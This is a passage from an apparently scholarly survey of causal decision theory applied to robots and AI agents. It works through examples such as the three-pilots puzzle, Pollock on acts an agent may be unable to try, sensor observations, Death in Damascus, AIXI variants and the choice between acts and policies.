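Other agents' faults can also distort a decision. In the 2022 blog post *The three pilots problem for CDT*, Schwarz develops a puzzle from a reader's comment. You are one of three pilots on a largely automated spaceship to Betelgeuse, and the only other destination within reach is a service station on a nearby moon. Cosmic rays have a small chance of hitting a pilot and making him issue random commands, so the ship changes course only if at least two pilots vote to divert. If rays have hit a pilot, the ship should divert so that he can get medical treatment. Otherwise it should continue. All three pilots know this, and you also know that no ray has hit you. The table gives Schwarz's payoffs.

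| Votes of the other two | Has a ray hit one of them? | You vote to continue | You vote to divert |
|---|---|---|---|
| both continue | no | 10 | 10 |
| both divert | no | 0 | 0 |
| one of each | no | 10 | 0 |
| both continue | yes | 0 | 0 |
| both divert | yes | 1 | 1 |
| one of each | yes | 0 | 1 |

Your vote changes the outcome only if the other two disagree. They have the same information and goals, so it seems that they would disagree only if a ray had hit one of them, in which case diverting is better. CDT therefore appears to recommend voting to divert. Suppose each of the others has a 0.01 chance of having been hit and votes to continue unless he has. Diverting then scores only about 0.01 more than continuing, because the others nearly always outvote you. But if every pilot reasons this way, the ship almost always flies to the service station for no reason.

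EDT avoids this, because your vote is evidence of how the other pilots will vote if no ray has hit them. If they vote as you do, continuing scores about 9.8 and diverting about 0.02. As Schwarz says, the puzzle feels like a prisoner's dilemma even though all the pilots want the same thing.

The ray here neither affects your vote nor is affected by it, unlike the damage in Soares and Fallenstein's case. CDT leaves out the correlation between your vote and the others' votes, but it includes the correlation between the others disagreeing and a ray having hit one of them.

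Schwarz finds a "tiny loophole". The other pilots might disagree without any ray if CDT permits both votes. If you thought each of them equally likely to vote either way, they would probably disagree for no medical reason about half the time, and you should vote to continue. But the others could reason in the same way and would then all vote to continue, which contradicts what you assumed about them. What you need is an equilibrium, a set of voting probabilities that is best for each pilot given that the others use it too. There are three:

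- Every pilot whom no ray has hit votes to divert.
- Every such pilot votes to continue with probability 0.9995 and to divert with probability 0.0005.
- Every such pilot votes to continue with probability 0.0005 and to divert with probability 0.9995.

In the second and third, the two votes have exactly the same expected utility. Let p be the probability that an unaffected pilot votes to continue. If no ray has hit the others and they disagree, continuing gains 10. If a ray has hit at least one of them and they disagree, diverting gains 1. The gains balance when

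10 × 0.99² × 2p(1 − p) = 0.00995

which gives p ≈ 0.9995 or 0.0005. (Schwarz describes 0.01 as the probability that "someone" has been hit, but his figures fit a chance of 0.01 for each pilot.)

If a rational pilot may aim for any of the three equilibria, you don't know which one the others have chosen. Your two possible votes would then be equally good only by a remarkable coincidence, so you shouldn't randomise, and you have no reason to expect the others to randomise either. Rays are then nearly the only explanation for a disagreement, so you should vote to divert. Schwarz prefers to say that when there are several equilibria, rationality requires the best one. Every pilot then votes to continue with probability 0.9995, and the ship almost certainly reaches Betelgeuse.

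This reply saves the voyage, but it relies on more than the expected causal consequences of each vote. The two votes have the same score at the best equilibrium, so a pilot's reason to continue 9,995 times in 10,000 comes from the requirement to choose that equilibrium. If the pilots were computers that received their instructions from one program, a designer could avoid the issue by making the program's instruction the action node, as with the agent in two halves. Ordinary CDT would then recommend continuing.

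### Acts that an agent may be unable to try

When we placed the action node at the command to cross the plank, we assumed that the robot could issue it. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, argues that there is always some doubt about this. He calls an act "infallibly performable" only if the agent is certain to be able to try and certain to succeed if she tries, and he doubts that any act meets both conditions.

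Ranking attempts, as in the case of the woman who may have no arms, deals with doubt about whether an act will succeed. But people can't always try. Pollock imagines throwing a wooden block into an incinerator and then asking you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying. You also couldn't try if he had only tricked you into thinking he had burned the block, so whether you can try depends on your beliefs as well as on the state of the block. Since there is always a delay between a decision and an act, you can't be sure when you decide what you will be able to try later.

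Pollock also rejects the proposal to rank decisions. Deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife and make him feel guilty, even if running would do neither. He thinks these effects of deciding don't bear on whether he ought to run. But in Hedden's example, a churchgoer expects God to punish the decision to stay home, and there the effects of deciding do seem to bear on what the agent ought to do, at least when the agent can't perform the act without deciding to.

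Pollock instead keeps ordinary acts as the options and changes how to score them. Multiplying an act's value by its chance of success is inadequate, because an attempt can cause harm even if it fails. For example, someone who tries to move a boulder with a pry bar may pull a muscle and leave the boulder where it was. Scoring the attempt would account for this harm, but the agent may be unable even to try.

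Multiplying the value of the attempt by the chance of being able to make it doesn't work either. Suppose you get 10 dollars whatever you do. Act A adds 10 dollars, but there is only a 0.5 chance that you will be able to try it. Act B adds 1 dollar and is certain to work. The products are 0.5 × 20 = 10 for A and 11 for B, although A is clearly better. The mistake is to discount the 10 dollars that you will get anyway, so Pollock discounts only what the attempt adds:

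EU(A) = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(nothing | can try A)]

EV is the ordinary expected value, and "nothing" means performing none of the alternatives. A now scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and B scores 1. The last term is calculated on the assumption that the agent can try A, since being able to try may itself be good news. For example, being able to rotate a twenty-dollar bill in your hand implies that you have twenty dollars, but that is no reason to rotate it.

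He proves that this measure ranks acts exactly as ordinary expected value ranks conditional policies of the form "try A if you can try A, and otherwise do nothing". Suppose the robot's ankle now works 99 percent of the time, so that commanding the legs to cross scores 89. The robot first has to load a balance program. Loading fails with probability 0.2, and the robot then stays where it is, which scores 60. It can instead take a detour worth 80, but not after waiting for the program. Crossing if it can is worth 0.8 × 89 + 0.2 × 60 = 83.2, so the robot should try to cross. If loading fails with probability 0.4, the policy is worth 77.4 and the robot should take the detour. The policy keeps the causal arrow that runs from loading to the command. Intervening on the command removes that arrow and would give 89 in both cases, because it sets the command even when the program hasn't loaded.

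Pollock's theory covers faults that spoil or prevent an attempt, but not harm caused by preparing for one. If a failed load wrecked the robot, an outcome worth −1,000, the policy would still score 83.2, because the formula gives a robot that can't try the value of doing nothing. The true value would be 0.8 × 89 + 0.2 × (−1,000) = −128.8. To include this harm, the designer would have to count loading the program as part of the attempt, which moves the action node upstream. Mullen's Brenda has the same problem with a demon that strikes when she is about to decide.

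The theory also doesn't help when damage causes an attempt. Pollock leaves open whether the probabilities in his formula are causal or evidential and says that his problem is separate from the one that led to CDT. With evidential probabilities, an agent that tries the better act only when damaged still scores the attempt at −10.

### Trembling hands

Game theorists have a simpler model of faults between choosing and moving, in which a player chooses one move but her hand may tremble and make another. According to *Trembling Hand Perfect Equilibrium*, Reinhard Selten introduced this model in 1975 to eliminate unreasonable equilibria. He kept only those that can survive some pattern of very rare mistakes.

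Suppose two players each choose top or bottom, and each gets 1 if both choose top and 0 otherwise. If both choose bottom, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose top by a slip of the hand, choosing top is better, so both choosing bottom is no longer an equilibrium.

Trembles of the simplest kind never change what a lone agent should choose. Suppose that with probability ε its hand picks one of the available moves at random, each equally likely, and let M be the average value of those moves. An option whose move is worth U(a) then scores

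(1 − ε) × U(a) + ε × M

The second term is the same for every option, so it does not affect the ranking. Errors matter to a lone agent when some options are riskier than others. On the plank, for example, only the command to cross can lead to a fall.

The agent may also be able to influence the risk. *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* studies players who can make fewer mistakes by controlling their actions more carefully, though doing so lowers their payoffs. Suppose the robot with the original ankle could lower its risk of falling from 5 percent to 1 percent by moving slowly, and moving slowly reduced its score by 10. A careful crossing would then score 89 − 10 = 79, which is better than staying. "Cross carefully" and "cross" are then separate options.

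The three-pilot case differs from trembling in Selten's sense, which changes only the move. If rays only scrambled votes and nobody ever needed treatment, continuing would always be best. Without rays, three votes to divert would still be an equilibrium, because no pilot could change the result alone. Even a tiny chance of a random vote would eliminate that equilibrium, because if the other two pilots happened to disagree, a vote to continue would be better. In Schwarz's puzzle, random votes have the opposite effect, because the ray that scrambles a vote also makes diverting the better choice.

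His model therefore covers random errors that occur after the choice, but not a particle that changes the choice itself or a crash that prevents the robot from choosing.

### Is a faulty output the agent's action?

Pollock treats an act as partly defined by the agent's intention. If he inadvertently types the letter "t" while moving his finger, typing it is not an act he performed. He calls this a convention and says one could also identify acts by the movements involved. On his convention, a robot that turns right because a particle changed a number in its register has not performed the act of turning right. We can apply CDT without settling this. As long as the action node is upstream of the register, the wrong turn is one of the possible effects of the robot's choice, and its disutility counts whether or not we call it an action.

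Faults inside the decision process are harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues' idea that a decision adapts to its consequences helps classify some of them. In the repair case, the damage makes the agent take the better act, but the agent would do the same thing if someone swapped the payoffs. Its output is therefore not a decision, just as a fall from the plank is not.

But suppose a particle changes the sign of a stored number, so that the robot that has the original ankle now values falling at +1,000 instead of −1,000. Commanding its legs to cross now scores 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 145, and it sets off. If staying were worth 150, it would stay. Its output still responds to what the options are worth to it, so by this test it is making a decision, and CDT recommends crossing to an agent with those utilities. The particle caused a hardware fault if "its decision process" means the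 process that the designer built, but not if it means the one now running, because nothing has gone wrong between the decision and the movement. To find the error, the designer would need a check outside the running process, such as a protected copy of the original number.

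## What counts as an observation

A follower of CDT conditions on her observations and intervenes on her action. Only conditioning gives her evidence about a variable's causes, so treating an observation as an action, or an action as an observation, can change CDT's advice.

Suppose a robot looks after a machine that overheats with probability 0.1. Shutting the machine down gains 10 if it is hot and loses 30 if it is not, and leaving it running scores 0. A perfect sensor makes a display read "hot" or "cool". If the robot finds that the display reads "hot", it becomes certain that the machine is hot, and shutting down scores 10. But the display also has a test button that forces it to read "hot". If the robot has pressed the button, the reading is no evidence of heat, so the probability stays at 0.1 and shutting down has an expected score of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−30) = −26. The robot will shut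 down a machine that is probably fine if it conditions on a forced reading but ignores having pressed the button, and it will leave a hot machine running if it treats a genuine reading as one it forced.

A variable can also change class over time. Before the robot presses the button, the reading is an effect of pressing it. Afterwards, the robot can condition on the reading, as long as it also conditions on having pressed the button.

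### The fact or the reading

With a perfect sensor, it doesn't matter whether the robot has observed that the machine is hot or only that the display reads "hot". Suppose instead that the sensor errs 5 percent of the time, whether the machine is hot or not. If the observation is "the machine is hot", shutting down still scores 10. If the observation is "the display reads hot", the probability of heat is

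(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

and shutting down has an expected loss of about 2.9, so the robot should leave the machine running. On 1,000 occasions the display would read "hot" about 140 times and be right 95 times. Shutting down each time would gain 950 and lose 1,350.

The robot receives the same signal in the 95 cases as in the other 45, so no program could make it shut the machine down in the 95 and leave it running in the 45. Yet that is what it ought to do if it observes the heat in the 95 cases and only seems to observe it in the others. Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, makes this objection to the view that what a system learns depends on what actually caused its stimulus. In another of his cases, an animal returns to check that a snake-like stick it left in a patch of grass is still there, but someone has taken the stick and a snake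 has crawled into its place. If the snake produces the same stimulus as the stick would have, the animal ought to become confident that it sees the stick.

A designer can often use the simpler description, "the machine is hot", as the observation and get the same advice. The robot should shut the machine down whenever the probability of heat is above 0.75, and a "hot" reading raises it that far if the sensor errs less than about 3.6 percent of the time. This limit depends on what else the robot knows. If the machine had been working hard and the prior probability of heat were 0.2, the sensor with a 5 percent error rate would be good enough, and shutting down after a "hot" reading would score about 3.

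### Tags for sensory signals

In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz works out what an agent should condition on by designing a robot that searches for mushrooms, tennis balls or landmines. Its light receptors can produce the same signal for a small cube nearby and a larger cube farther away, or for a red cube in white light and a white cube in red light.

One design stores, for each signal, a fixed probability for each possible cause. Suppose a signal is equally likely under two causes, and earlier evidence has given the robot a credence of 0.9 in one of them. When the signal arrives, this design resets the credence to 0.5 and discards the earlier evidence. Schwarz prefers to store the probability of each signal given each cause, as with the 5 percent error rate above. The credence then stays at 0.9, because both causes make the signal equally likely.

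This design requires the robot to have probabilities for its signals, which are complicated electrical events. Schwarz doesn't think a robot needs to understand electrochemistry to find mushrooms, so he gives each signal an arbitrary tag. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of its tag and conditions on it. These tags are the counterpart of the labels for decisions, and Schwarz describes *Objects of Choice*, his paper on options, as in some respects "a dual" of his paper on perception. Like a label, a tag doesn't describe the electrical event. If an engineer fitted receptors with different electrical outputs, she would have to reassign the tags to the new signals, but she might not have to change the robot's beliefs about the world.

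The tags also provide a way to determine the new probabilities from the experience and the agent's earlier state, which Jeffrey conditionalization lacked. The machine's new probability of heat, 0.68, follows from the prior and the error rate.

A robot that conditions on tags can also handle repeated evidence. In Schwarz's example, the robot thinks a tablecloth is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and a certain signal has probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 otherwise. The signal raises the probability of green to 1/2. When the robot looks again from the same place, it expects the same signal whatever the colour is, so the second look changes almost nothing. Similarly, a "hot" reading from a second, independent sensor would raise the probability of heat to about 0.98 and make shutting down worth about 9, while a second reading from the original sensor would add nothing if its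 errors persist. A robot that had recorded "the machine is hot" as its observation could not distinguish these two readings, because it would already be certain of the heat.

Schwarz admits that the model gives sensible results only if the agent starts with sensible probabilities. A robot could start out expecting a certain signal from red cloth on its first look and the same signal from blue cloth on its second. If it received that signal both times, it might decide that the cloth was red after the first look and blue after the second.

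Observations also need a time. A robot approaching a wall may receive a signal that the wall is 5 metres away and then one that it is 4 metres away. If it stored both distances without times, it would have to conclude that one signal was wrong. Schwarz (2026), in *Integrating centred information*, points out that he can see a red wall about a metre ahead, but his eyesight doesn't give him his identity or the date. A robot that doesn't know whether a "hot" reading is current or an hour old has to consider both possibilities before it shuts anything down.

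### Where inputs end and internal states begin

The machine's heat may produce a voltage in the sensor, a number on a wire and a word in memory before the robot makes its choice. Any of these could count as the reading. *Imaginary Foundations* ties the tag to a signal from the sense organ, but the robot's designer still has to decide where the sense organ ends.

The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives a formal vocabulary for this. It starts by supposing a Cartesian boundary, which is a line between agent and environment that only observations and actions cross. A Cartesian world model then has seven parts. Four are sets, which contain the possible states of the environment, the possible observations, the agent's possible internal states and its possible actions. The other three are functions:

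- *Observe* gives the probability of each observation in each state of the environment.
- *Orient* gives the probability of each internal state after each observation.
- *Execute* gives the probability of each new state of the environment, given the old state and the agent's action.

When the essay models agents that reason about themselves, it adds another function, from internal states to actions. In one example, an agent can reach the world only through a computer. Its possible observations are all the images a 1080 by 1920 pixel monitor can show, and its actions are key presses and mouse movements. For the robot with the unreliable sensor, *observe* includes the 5 percent error rate, *orient* turns a "hot" reading into a credence of 0.68 in heat, and *execute* describes what shutting down does to the machine.

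The essay doesn't derive the boundary from a physical description of the agent. In the model, the environment can affect internal states only through observations. A particle that flips a bit in the robot's memory breaks this rule, unless the designer counts the flip as a strange observation or as random error in *orient*.

The designer's choice of what counts as the observation can change the advice. Suppose the sensor errs 3 percent of the time, and the memory cell that stores its reading flips 1 percent of the time. If the robot conditions on the sensor's output, it considers only the 3 percent error rate, so the probability of heat is 0.78 and shutting down scores about 1.3. If it conditions on the stored reading, the total error rate is about 3.9 percent, so the probability of heat is 0.73 and shutting down scores about −0.8.

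The word in memory is the better choice, because it is the only information the robot has when it compares its options. If the robot conditioned on the sensor's output, it would be assuming that its memory was correct. The observation has to come late so that the calculation includes the earlier faults, just as placing the action node early, at the command, kept the later faults in the plank calculation. A designer could still treat the sensor's output as the observation if she put the memory error into *orient* and worked out the best action for each internal state. She would get the right advice, but only because the internal state would then be serving as the observation.

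An observation taken from a later stage of perceptual processing may contain less information. Schwarz considers an eye with a million receptors, each of which can distinguish 10 kinds of light. The eye can receive 10 to the power of 1,000,000 possible patterns, far too many for a system to store what each one implies. Perceptual systems therefore compress the patterns into edges, shapes and colours, and he suggests that only the compressed result reaches the system's general model of the world. Different states of the world can produce the same result, so the system still has to weigh those states against each other.

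Compression can make a robot miss good options. Suppose half of the "hot" readings from the 5 percent sensor come with a very high measured temperature, and the machine is actually hot in 93 percent of these cases. Shutting down would then score about 7. A robot that stores only the word "hot" can't distinguish these cases from the others, so it leaves the machine running. Its designer could have it store the temperature too, but calling the temperature an observation would not help a robot that has already discarded it.

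### Death in Damascus

A robot's memory may also contain traces of its own deliberation, such as a number that shows which option the robot currently favors. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) described a case in which such evidence matters. A man in Damascus knows that Death will be waiting for him at midnight in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that he will survive only if he is in the other city. Death predicted his movements weeks ago, and Death's predictions are very reliable.

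Suppose that surviving is worth 100 and dying 0, that the prediction is right with probability 0.99, and that q is the man's credence that the appointment is in Damascus. The prediction is already made, so an intervention on his journey leaves q unchanged. The scores are

staying in Damascus: 100 × (1 − q)

going to Aleppo: 100 × q

If he is 90 percent confident that he will stay, q is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. Going scores 89.2 and staying scores 10.8, so CDT recommends Aleppo. But if he accepts the advice and becomes 90 percent confident that he will go, q falls to 0.108 and the scores swap. His only new evidence about Death is his own inclination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any rule of maximising expected utility has to specify which information its probabilities rest on.

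If the inclination doesn't count as an observation, the man sets off for Aleppo with strong evidence that Death is waiting there. James Joyce (2012) holds that he has to take this evidence into account before he acts, since it is freely available. He can do so by lowering his confidence in staying a little, recalculating the scores and repeating. (If he changed his mind completely each time, he would go back and forth forever.) He stops when he is equally confident of staying and going, where both options score 50. If the journey to Aleppo lowered the score for going by 10, he would stop when his confidence in staying was 0.55, where both score 45.

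At that point CDT no longer favours either city. He may regret his choice as soon as he makes it. Frank Arntzenius, who gave a similar account in 2008, thinks this regret counts against the rationality of the choice, but Joyce denies this. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

Another proposal is to judge each option by the information the agent would have if he chose it, and to accept an option only if it is still best given that information. Given that he stays, q is 0.99 and he would do better to go, and given that he goes, he would do better to stay, so neither option passes. Flipping a coin does pass if Death can't predict how it lands.

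Isaac Levi would object to the whole calculation because he holds, much as Spohn does, that an agent has no degrees of belief about the acts she is choosing among. On this view, the man has no 90 percent confidence to start from. Joyce answers that CDT can do without such credences but that an agent may have them. They are hard to measure with bets, because betting on one's own act may influence it. Joyce also holds that an agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her acts to her earlier evidence. The man could have stayed in Damascus every night of his life and still be confident of leaving, because his decision to leave is new evidence.

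Even if a decision counts as new evidence, an agent can take it into account in two ways. Conditioning discards every possibility in which the agent decides otherwise. Imaging instead moves the probability of each such possibility to the most similar one in which she makes the decision. When the man decides on Aleppo, conditioning treats the decision like a reading and lowers q to 0.01. Imaging treats it like a press of the test button and leaves q unchanged, because the most similar possibility in which he decides on Aleppo has the same appointment.

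Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that in some cases an agent can bring herself to perform the best act only if she updates on her decision by imaging. Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, goes further and thinks a genuinely causal theory needs imaging. He criticises Lewis's version for using conditioning, which he says gives it EDT's underlying attitude of "the agent as evidence-maker".

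For a robot, Joyce's view has the advantage of treating all stored information alike. If a word in memory that depends on the machine's temperature counts as an observation, a stored number that shows which option the robot is leaning toward seems to count too. The only obvious difference is that using the number changes it, and Joyce's view allows for that because the robot revises its credences gradually.

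The effect of the evidence on the ranking also depends on what the options are. In a case by Andy Egan, an assassin knows that pulling the trigger is a sign of a brain lesion that ruins his aim. Egan thinks CDT wrongly recommends shooting. In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails if the options are intentions.

### Past acts as evidence

As in the case of the damaged agent, a follower of CDT can use an act as evidence once she has performed it, but not while she is comparing her options. AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, never uses its own acts as evidence. It considers, roughly, every environment a program could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. Each hypothesis takes the agent's acts as inputs and assigns probabilities to what it will perceive, so perceptions change the weights of the hypotheses but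 acts alone do not.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI with a variant, joint AIXI, whose hypotheses predict acts and perceptions together. In this variant, an act adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted it, so the agent can learn about its own condition from its behaviour. Suppose a robot is 50–50 on whether its hardware is sound, and thinks that it turns left 90 percent of the time if the hardware is sound and 10 percent if it is damaged. After a left turn, an agent like AIXI would still be 50–50, whereas an agent like joint AIXI would be 90 percent confident that its hardware is sound.

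However, joint AIXI also conditions on the act it is still considering. When it evaluates a left turn, it already has a credence of 0.9 that its hardware is sound, which is why Wyeth and Hutter describe it as using a kind of evidential decision theory.

Having to predict acts can also interfere with learning what follows from them. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which each perception copies the act before it. They prove that for some sequences of acts, the probability joint AIXI assigns to a perfect record of copying shrinks towards zero. In the original AIXI, this probability never falls below a fixed positive value. But the proof lets an adversary pick the acts, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. They also prove that rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities in a standard way lets it learn any deterministic environment, including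 this one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that they use joint AIXI to illustrate what can go wrong and don't propose it as a solution.

### The intended act and the executed act

Both versions of AIXI have one symbol for the agent's act at each step, and the original assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. A robot with faulty steering may execute a different act from the one it intended, so its designer has to decide which of the two goes in the record.

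To evaluate its next command, a robot needs a record of its past commands, including those it failed to carry out. Suppose it has commanded a left turn 100 times in a realistic simulator. In 80 trials it turned left and reached its charger, worth 10. In the other 20 the steering jammed, and it went straight ahead and down a staircase, worth −40. If the record lists commands, the command to turn left scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0, and the robot should stay put, which is worth 3. If the record lists executed turns, it contains 80 left turns, all ending at the charger. "Turn left" then scores 10, and the robot issues a command that sends it down the stairs one time in five.

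To work out where it is now, the robot also needs to know what it actually did. If it has just commanded a left turn and a wheel sensor indicates that the steering jammed, it shouldn't conclude that it is near the charger. A robot without a wheel sensor knows only the command, and should assign a probability of 0.8 to having turned. The designer can record the command as the past value of the action node and the sensor's reading as an observation.

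The recorded command is also a word in memory, and a fault can change it. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, a robot that finds "left" in its record can't be certain that it commanded a left turn. It has to allow for errors in the record as it does for errors in the sensor.

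## Which policies are available

Once a designer knows what a robot can observe and do, she can write down its possible policies. For a robot that looks after a machine, one policy is to shut it down whenever the machine's display reads "hot" and otherwise leave it running. An agent that chooses among such rules sometimes behaves differently from one that chooses each act when the time comes. A user of CDT therefore has to say whether the options are acts or policies and, if they are policies, which ones are available.

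### When a rule does better than separate acts

Often the choice makes no difference. Suppose again that the machine is hot with probability 0.1, that shutting it down gains 10 if it is hot and loses 30 if it is not, and that the sensor is perfect. The robot has four policies. Shutting down only on "hot" scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, never shutting down scores 0, always shutting down scores −26, and shutting down only on "cool" scores −27. A robot that waits for the reading and then picks the better act also shuts down only on "hot", so it acts the same way as a robot that follows the best policy.

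If x is an observation and π(x) is the action that policy π assigns to it, the policy's value is

U(π) = Σₓ P(x) · Σₒ P(o | do(A = π(x)), x) · u(o)

As long as P(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and what follows x depends only on the act assigned to x, one can maximise each term of the sum separately, which means choosing the best act after each observation.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which P(x) does depend on the policy. A researcher has the source code of a wealthy trading program and can predict its actions perfectly. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program 150 million dollars each unless the program wires him 100 million within a day. He hates risk, so he releases the virus only if he is sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the program 100 million and refusing costs it 150 million, so a program that follows CDT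 pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A program whose policy is to refuse never faces the virus and loses nothing.

The case doesn't require a perfect predictor. Suppose the researcher always blackmails programs that would pay, and has a probability e of mistakenly blackmailing a program that would refuse. Refusing then costs 150e million on average, which is less than the 100 million cost of paying if e is below two thirds.

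Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent choosing among policies can always match one that responds to each observation separately, because "do whatever is best given what you observe" is itself a policy. They concede that it may seem strange for the program to refuse when it can see the virus. The program acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing a real virus or was only part of the researcher's prediction.

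Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, gave an example in 2010 that involves no prediction. Someone copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its label and must answer A or B without communicating. Each wins 10 dollars if the answers differ and nothing if they match. There are four rules: always answer A, always answer B, answer A with label 1 and B with label 2, or the reverse. The copies win only under the two rules that use the labels.

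A copy that chooses its act alone cannot guarantee success. Let r be its credence that the other copy will answer A. Answering A is then worth 10 × (1 − r) dollars, and answering B is worth 10r dollars. If r is 0.4 for both copies, both answer A and win nothing. If r is 0.5 for both, the answers tie, and nothing ensures that the copies will break the tie in opposite ways. If a copy instead supposes that the other will give the same answer it does, both answers are worth zero.

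An agent that compares rules still finds two equally good ones. But the copies run the same program, so any fixed way of breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, leads both to the same rule. A follower of CDT can reason this way if she chooses the rule before the copying, because her choice then causes both answers. After the copying, she needs some other reason to treat one choice as settling both answers.

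### Counting the policies

An agent with n possible observations and m actions has mⁿ deterministic policies, because it can pair each observation with any of the m actions. Ten sensors that each read 0 or 1 can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 observations, so a robot with two actions has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. No computer could score them one by one. When the terms of the sum are independent, 1,024 comparisons between two acts, one for each observation, are enough to find the best policy. This shortcut can fail in cases like the blackmail or the labelled copies.

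Soares and Fallenstein count any function from observations to actions as a policy, but a robot can follow only those its hardware can store. With ten sensors, this limit excludes almost no policies, since a table with one bit for each observation takes up 128 bytes. The limit matters once the robot can remember earlier readings. If its tenth act may depend on all ten readings so far, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of readings, and the table for that one act needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ bits.

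But a robot doesn't need to store a table to follow a rule. A short program that adds up the readings and stops the robot when the total passes 50 responds to every one of those sequences. This suggests limiting policies by program length instead. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of at most 100 bits, so they can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰²⁴ policies for ten sensors. Producing all of them would require at least one program of 1,024 bits or more, because only 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 programs are shorter. A limit on length keeps regular rules, such as "stop if any sensor reads 1", and removes most irregular ones. Which rules have short programs depends on the programming language, and some short programs take too long to run.

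A restricted list of policies can omit a policy even though every act in that policy is available. Suppose a machine is cold with probability 0.1, normal with probability 0.7 and hot with probability 0.2. Shutting it down gains 10 if it is cold or hot and loses 30 if it is normal. The best of the eight policies is to shut down on "cold" and "hot", which scores 3. If the robot's program can store only one threshold and shuts the machine down at or above it, four policies remain, and the best of them is to shut down on "hot" alone, which scores 2. Under that policy the robot leaves a cold machine running, although it could shut the machine down and gain 10. A threshold low enough to shut down a cold machine would also shut down a normal one.

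Here, an agent that picks the best act after each reading does better than one that picks the best threshold. Soares and Fallenstein's argument that policy selection never does worse therefore depends on the list of policies including the policy of taking the best act after each observation. If the robot's hardware can compare acts after each reading, that policy is available to it, even if the threshold program can't express it.

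### Adding a coin

The count of mⁿ leaves out policies that use chance. Suppose you may take only one of two boxes, and a predictor puts 100 dollars in the one she expects you to leave. If she can foresee any fixed choice, you win nothing by always taking the left box or always taking the right one. If you choose by flipping a coin whose result she can't foresee, you win 50 dollars on average, wherever she puts the money.

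Whether CDT recommends the coin depends on which node you treat as the action. Let q be your credence that the money is on the left. If you intervene on the act, the left box scores 100q, the right box scores 100 × (1 − q) and the coin scores 50. The coin's score is the average of the other two, so it is never higher than the better box's score. If you intervene on the rule that the predictor examined, the two fixed choices score 0 and the coin scores 50.

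The coin's bias matters too. If you take the left box with probability p, and the predictor knows p but not how the coin will land, she puts the money in the box you are less likely to take. On average you then win the smaller of 100p and 100 × (1 − p) dollars, so a fair coin is best.

Flipping a coin can help an agent even when there is no predictor. If Dai's copies couldn't see their labels, they would have only two deterministic policies, "answer A" and "answer B", and both would fail because the copies would give the same answer. If each copy flipped its own coin, their answers would differ half the time, and each would win 5 dollars on average.

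A designer should admit a randomised policy only if the robot can carry it out. Many programs generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number. A predictor who knows both can work out the result, so using such a program against her is equivalent to making a fixed choice. A robot has more policies if it has a source of physical noise that she can't predict. With one fair coin and two actions, it has three possibilities for each observation (either action, or a coin toss between them), which makes 3¹⁰²⁴ policies for the ten sensors. If it can use any probability, it has infinitely many.

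### Planning a series of acts

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study an agent that acts and then perceives something at each of a fixed number of steps. The agent is physically part of its environment, which has a state the agent can't see directly, such as whether the agent has a parasite or what a predictor has put in a box. This hidden state can influence the agent's acts and perceptions, and each act and perception can influence everything after it. A policy assigns an act to every possible history of acts and perceptions. The agent also has credences about which acts it will take.

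They find two natural ways to extend EDT to this setting. The agent can treat as evidence about the hidden state either its next act alone or all the acts its policy prescribes, including those for situations that may never arise.

In one of their examples, an agent has a parasite with probability 0.5. A doctor can remove it for a fee of 4, and leaving it untreated means a loss of 10. An agent who skips the doctor will certainly meet a kitten if healthy, and will meet one with probability 0.2 if infected. Petting the kitten is worth 1. Infected agents pet it 80 percent of the time and healthy ones 20 percent, so both versions of EDT recommend not petting. Under the version that conditions on the next act, skipping the doctor has a value of about −4.3, which is worse than −4 for going. Under the version that conditions on the whole policy, skipping has a value of about −3.5, so this version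 recommends staying away, because the agent's plan not to pet a kitten counts as evidence of health before any kitten has appeared.

This result depends on the model counting an idle movement as an act. An agent that meets no kitten still has a second act with two options, each taken with probability 0.5, and neither option has any effect. A complete policy has to specify this idle act, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of the histories without a kitten, and the agent is infected in all of those. Without the idle act, the policy version would score skipping the doctor at about −5.1 and would recommend going.

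CDT doesn't split in this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the next act and intervening on all the acts in a policy give the same probabilities for the next perception. If h is the history so far, s the hidden state, a the next act and e the next perception, both give

Σₛ P(s | h) · P(e | s, h, a)

When an agent conditions on its later acts, its calculation includes the probability of each act given the hidden state, which makes the acts evidence about that state. Intervening on the acts removes these probabilities. The only remaining terms for later steps are the probabilities of later perceptions, which sum to 1 and drop out of the calculation. In the example, the value of skipping the doctor under CDT is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.6 × 1 = −4.4, where 0.6 is the probability of meeting a kitten and petting it, so CDT recommends going to the doctor.

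The proof assumes that causes come before their effects, that the agent's interventions do not change the hidden state, and that policies are deterministic. The model also gives every act a nonzero probability in every hidden state, so that an evidential agent can condition on any act.

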